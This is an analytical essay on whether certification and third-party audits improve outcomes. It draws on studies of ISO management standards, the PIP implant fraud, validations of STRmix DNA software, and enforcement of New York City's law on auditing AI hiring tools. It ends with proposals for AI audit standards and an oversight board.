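Researchers can study certification by comparing organisations that have it with similar ones that don't. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for this, but they can study three older management system standards this way: ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental management, and OHSAS 18001 for safety at work, which ISO 45001 has replaced. These standards work like ISO/IEC 42001, and none sets a limit on defects, pollution or injuries.

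### Better companies or better conduct

Companies choose whether to apply for certification, and safer ones may be more likely to apply, so certified factories should be compared with uncertified ones that had similar injury rates beforehand. Suppose a group of factories had 8 injuries a year per 100 workers before applying, when the average was 10, and now has 5.6. If uncertified factories that also had 8 at that time now have 7, certification accounts for the difference between 7 and 5.6, a 20% reduction. Comparing the certified factories with all uncertified ones, which now average 9, would overstate the reduction at 38%, because that gap partly reflects how much safer the certified factories were before they applied.

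Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, made this kind of comparison for OHSAS 18001. They combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data and matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20%. Cases that required a job change or restricted duties fell by 24%. The result is not conclusive proof, although BSI, which sells such certificates and puts the sample at roughly 300 certified workplaces, calls it that. Matching only removes differences that researchers can observe. A new manager who cares about safety, for example, might apply for the certificate and also prevent injuries in unrelated ways.

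Other studies of safety certificates have had mixed results. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) followed 211 listed American manufacturers and found better safety, productivity and profits after certification. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) used a 2021 survey to compare matched pairs of certified and uncertified workplaces in South Korea. The certified workplaces had better internal arrangements for safety but no significant difference in injuries or deaths. A critic of process standards would predict this result, but a single survey taken soon after the standard came out can't show what happens later.

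Simple comparisons of certified and uncertified companies can be badly misleading. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) used a Spanish government survey of 5,147 companies, 1,898 of them certified. Per 1,000 employees, certified companies had fewer minor accidents than uncertified ones (54 compared with 62) and fewer serious accidents (0.8 compared with 1.3), but more deaths (0.59 compared with 0.05). Only the difference in deaths was statistically significant. Certification is very unlikely to have caused the additional deaths. Companies in dangerous sectors obtained it more often, perhaps to reassure customers and officials.

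The evidence on ISO 14001 is just as mixed. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. A Swedish study, *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, compared 66 certified firms with 50 uncertified ones over 12 years in six environmental areas and found no significant differences.

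*Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (Blackman 2011) used data on more than 80,000 plants in Mexico, 298 of them certified. Plants that environmental regulators had recently fined were more likely to seek a certificate. Regulators then fined the certified plants just as often as similar uncertified ones. Certifiers are supposed to require compliance with environmental law, but Blackman notes that some are stricter about this than others.

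Blackman also describes an American study by King and colleagues, which found that plants that introduced an environmental management system reduced their toxic emissions, but that having the system certified made no further difference. Facilities that put ISO 14001 into practice thoroughly have performed better than uncertified ones, but certified facilities as a group have not.

Many studies of ISO 14001 do not measure pollution. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, reviewed 94 papers and found that 81% relied on people's perceptions of the environmental effects and only 14% on databases. Most respondents were environmental managers, who had often introduced the standard themselves. All 14 papers on legal compliance reported an improvement, compared with only two of the six on water pollution, which is harder to judge from an office.

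ISO 9001 most clearly benefits the companies that adopt it. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. Injury rates among adopters fell only slightly.

A 20% reduction in injuries is worthwhile, and it is evidence that management standards are more than paperwork. But certification may not have the same effect in AI. Employers pay for many injuries through insurance and lost work, and governments count injuries whether or not the employer is certified. Nobody counts the good applicants whom a ranking tool rejects, and the tool's provider doesn't pay for them. Even if certification cut Birch's gap of 9 percentage points by a fifth, Birch's tool would shortlist 22.8% of women and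 30% of men, a ratio of 0.76.

### The implants that passed eight inspections

Certification works worst when a company deceives its auditors. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, had a quality system certified by its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit. PIP was meanwhile filling many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Its founder later told police that his staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court sent the founder to prison.

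A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved gel. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all necessary steps to find out whether it did. The court left the conditions for damages to national law.

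National courts then reached different conclusions. The German courts rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by a large group of women. By then the EU had changed its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies now have to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

The PIP case shows a weakness in any audit that compares a company's records only with its procedures, although one fraudulent company can't show how often certification fails. If Birch tested a carefully tuned version of its ranking tool and sold another, the test report and the manager's signature would both be in order. An auditor could catch this by arriving unannounced, copying the version that customers are using that day and running the test again.

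### Five compliant audits of DNA software

An audit can also fall short without anyone lying, because of how the standard is worded. The best evidence comes from forensic laboratories. A crime-scene sample often contains DNA from several people. Software compares this mixture with a suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if they did not. An analyst must first estimate how many people contributed. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases.

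ASB 018 is a 2020 American standard for validating probabilistic genotyping software, which is used to interpret DNA evidence. It includes tests that a laboratory must complete before using the software in real cases. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treat these validations as audits. They reviewed five reports on the program STRmix, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach, Florida. All five could be read as complying with ASB 018, yet they fell short of its aims at every stage.

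| Stage | Aim of the standard | What laboratories did | Wording that allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the people who use it | Two gave the software the true number of contributors, which analysts don't know in real cases | Validation must "include evaluating" user inputs, with no required measurement |
| Expectations | Define acceptable performance in advance | Reports called results "expected" or "high" without having set a figure | Laboratories must "address" accuracy |
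| Testing | Use enough samples of enough kinds | Maryland tested whether repeated runs agree on a single four-person sample | Studies must be "sufficient" |
| Judgement | Restrict use where the software fails | None ruled out any type of sample | The term "limitations" has no definition |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the work | Reports described samples as "varying" in their amounts of DNA | Records that outsiders can use are "incumbent upon" the laboratory, a phrase weaker than "shall" |

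The gap in scope probably matters most. In one of the New York validations, analysts estimated the number of contributors themselves, and their estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. The laboratories that supplied the true number did not test this step, at which people often go wrong. In some cases the developer may also have done part of the laboratory's work. According to the memo that opens the Colorado report, the developer had submitted the summary and data files.

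ASB 018 tells laboratories to "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". It's hard to see how anyone could fail to do that. A version that a laboratory could fail might read:

> Before testing, the laboratory shall state the highest error rate it will accept. Its own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors to at least 60 mixtures of each size, without knowing the true number, and run the software with their estimates. An error is a result that points towards a person who did not contribute or away from one who did. The laboratory shall report the share of mixtures with an error and its 95% upper bound. If the upper bound exceeds the stated limit for any size, the laboratory shall not use the software on mixtures of that size.

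If a laboratory tests 60 mixtures without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is just under 5%. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures for some of its main results. Even if none had produced an error, the upper bound would have been about 16%. A laboratory with a limit of 5% would therefore have to test many more five-person mixtures or stop analysing them. The laboratory would still choose its own limit, as Birch does, but a defence lawyer could challenge a limit of 20% in court much more easily than a report that calls the software's sensitivity "high".

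Some judges enforce these limits. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had validated. In another, the judge counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence, which means a weak standard can help weak evidence reach a jury.

Jin and colleagues chose the most lenient reading of each requirement, and an accreditation body might be stricter. They examined only five of the roughly 100 reports that probably exist, and only Maryland's claimed to comply with ASB 018. Three of the five were older than the standard, which makes them weaker evidence of how laboratories respond to it but also suggests that laboratories could comply without changing their existing practices.

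### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, is the closest thing to a real test of compulsory AI audits. Employers' main duties, as summarized in DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, are to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

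The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor compares selection rates, as in the ranking tool's ratio of 0.70. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

The choice between these two methods can change the result a good deal. Suppose the ranking tool's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for men and women, and 30% of men and 21% of women score high enough for an interview. About 56% of the men and 44% of the women then score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.80, although the ratio of interview rates is 0.70. The median is convenient for an auditor who doesn't know what cutoff employers will use, but recruiters with thousands of applications look only at the top of the list.

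The law sets no minimum ratio and covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. Under the city's rules, a tool does this roughly when the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person. An employer that says its recruiters give equal weight to the score and the CV can conclude that it needs no audit.

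In the first large study, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law, which is what the title refers to.

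The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), his report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations.

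According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), officials struggled most to spot violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. A system that relies on complaints will therefore tend to miss the employers that disclose the least. The city promised improvements after the Comptroller's audit. A sensible first step would be to require every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and to explain any exemption it claims.

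Local Law 144 has led some employers to publish ratios that would not otherwise exist, and auditors have gained experience. There is little evidence that it has made hiring fairer. To find out, researchers would need selection rates from before and after the law, including those of employers that published nothing.

### What an AI auditor still lacks

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts AI auditing with auditing in finance, healthcare and ordinary software, where auditors can draw on established tools, measures and expertise. AI developers often treat documentation as optional, which leaves auditors with little to examine. Companies' internal audits don't make up for this, because their results rarely reach outsiders and the public doubts their independence.

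The table compares an AI auditor's position with that of an accountant who audits a company listed on an American stock exchange.

| | Auditor of a listed company's accounts | Auditor of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Law and accounting standards define the accounts to check | The client usually negotiates it, unless a law such as New York's fixes it |
| Access | Can refuse to give an opinion if the company withholds records | Depends mostly on the contract |
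| Competence | Licensed accountants, in a firm registered with a public oversight board | ISO/IEC 42006 has rules for audits of management systems; few rules cover tests of the AI itself |
| Independence | Can't sell the client most kinds of consulting | New York bars auditors with a stake in the tool or its vendor; rules elsewhere are patchy |
| Report | A standard opinion, which can be adverse | No common format |
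| Duty to act | Regulators can reject accounts with an adverse opinion | Clients can usually ignore the findings |

One AI audit report might cover only the model and another the whole hiring process, so a buyer cannot tell from the word "audit" what was examined. The ASB 018 reports had this problem even though they all dealt with the same software.

Auditor independence has the best experimental evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a trial with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the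 plants reduced their pollution.

AI providers choose and pay their certifiers and most of their auditors, so the Gujarat result is highly relevant to them. But the Gujarat auditors measured pollution against a numerical limit, and a regulator could punish plants that exceeded it. Randomly assigning auditors would help much less with Birch's tool, because even an honest auditor would have no limit to compare the ratio with.

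The lack of a duty to act on findings would limit the value of an audit even if everything else were in place. A law could require the provider to publish a response to each finding within, say, 60 days and either correct the problem or give reasons for not doing so. It could also bar the sale of a tool while a serious finding remained open. Medical device regulators already have powers of this kind. Without such powers, an employer can read a damning report and still renew its licence for the tool.

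### Proposals for audit standards and an oversight board

Jin and colleagues want audit standards to name who does each task, set a minimum amount of work, and require any step that later steps depend on. A laboratory, for example, would have to list the kinds of samples it plans to analyse before claiming to have tested a representative range. They also want people outside the profession, including defence lawyers, to help write the requirements, because the users of a standard tend to ask for flexibility.

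Precise, detailed rules can stop auditors from using their judgement in unusual cases. Jin and colleagues ask each laboratory to commit to a limit it could fail to meet, rather than asking for one threshold for every laboratory. This is reasonable for DNA software, where defence lawyers may challenge the limit. In hiring, there is usually no opposing party to do so, so a recruitment standard would have to set the limit itself.

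*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the most capable models, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Readers could use the level to judge how thorough an audit was, which they can't do from a statement that "independent experts reviewed the model." The scale would not set how safe the model has to be.

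Other researchers want a public body to supervise the auditors. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues draw on finance, where Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 after accounting scandals. That board registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. An AI board could do the same, and also control auditors' access to confidential models and collect reports of incidents. California's planned system of voluntary audits is a modest step in this direction.

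An oversight board would have prevented some of the problems described here. It could have inspected a sample of New York's bias audits, or asked why a developer was helping to validate its own DNA software. However, it would have to recruit from the few people who understand the most advanced models, many of whom work for the companies that need auditing.

Cost is the most common objection. Blackman cites American figures of about $270 to $1,460 per employee for introducing an ISO 14001 system and having it audited, or $13,500 to $73,000 for a company of 50 people. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small provider of hiring tools might leave the market. Regulators can reduce the burden by letting customers share an audit, as New York already does under certain conditions for employers that use the same tool. However, a ratio calculated from many employers' applicants may hide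 a much worse one at a single employer.

Companies also worry that an honest audit will be used against them in court. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected applicants a reason to sue. If it publishes nothing, the city can fine it up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day can count as a separate violation. These fines could add up, but only if officials notice the violations, and the Comptroller's findings suggest that they often didn't. Promising employers immunity would encourage them to publish, but it would harm the applicants the law is meant to protect. Frequent inspections and higher fines for not publishing would be a better way to get employers to publish.

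Auditors also fear liability. If they had to compensate everyone harmed by a system they had approved, few insurers would cover them and careful firms might refuse the riskiest clients, but if they could never be sued, clients could choose the least thorough auditor. The ruling in *Schmitt* suggests a middle course, in which auditors are liable for ignoring warning signs but do not guarantee the product. This would require a specific audit standard, because a court can easily establish whether an auditor tested 60 mixtures or visited without notice but would struggle to decide whether the auditor had "considered" the risk.
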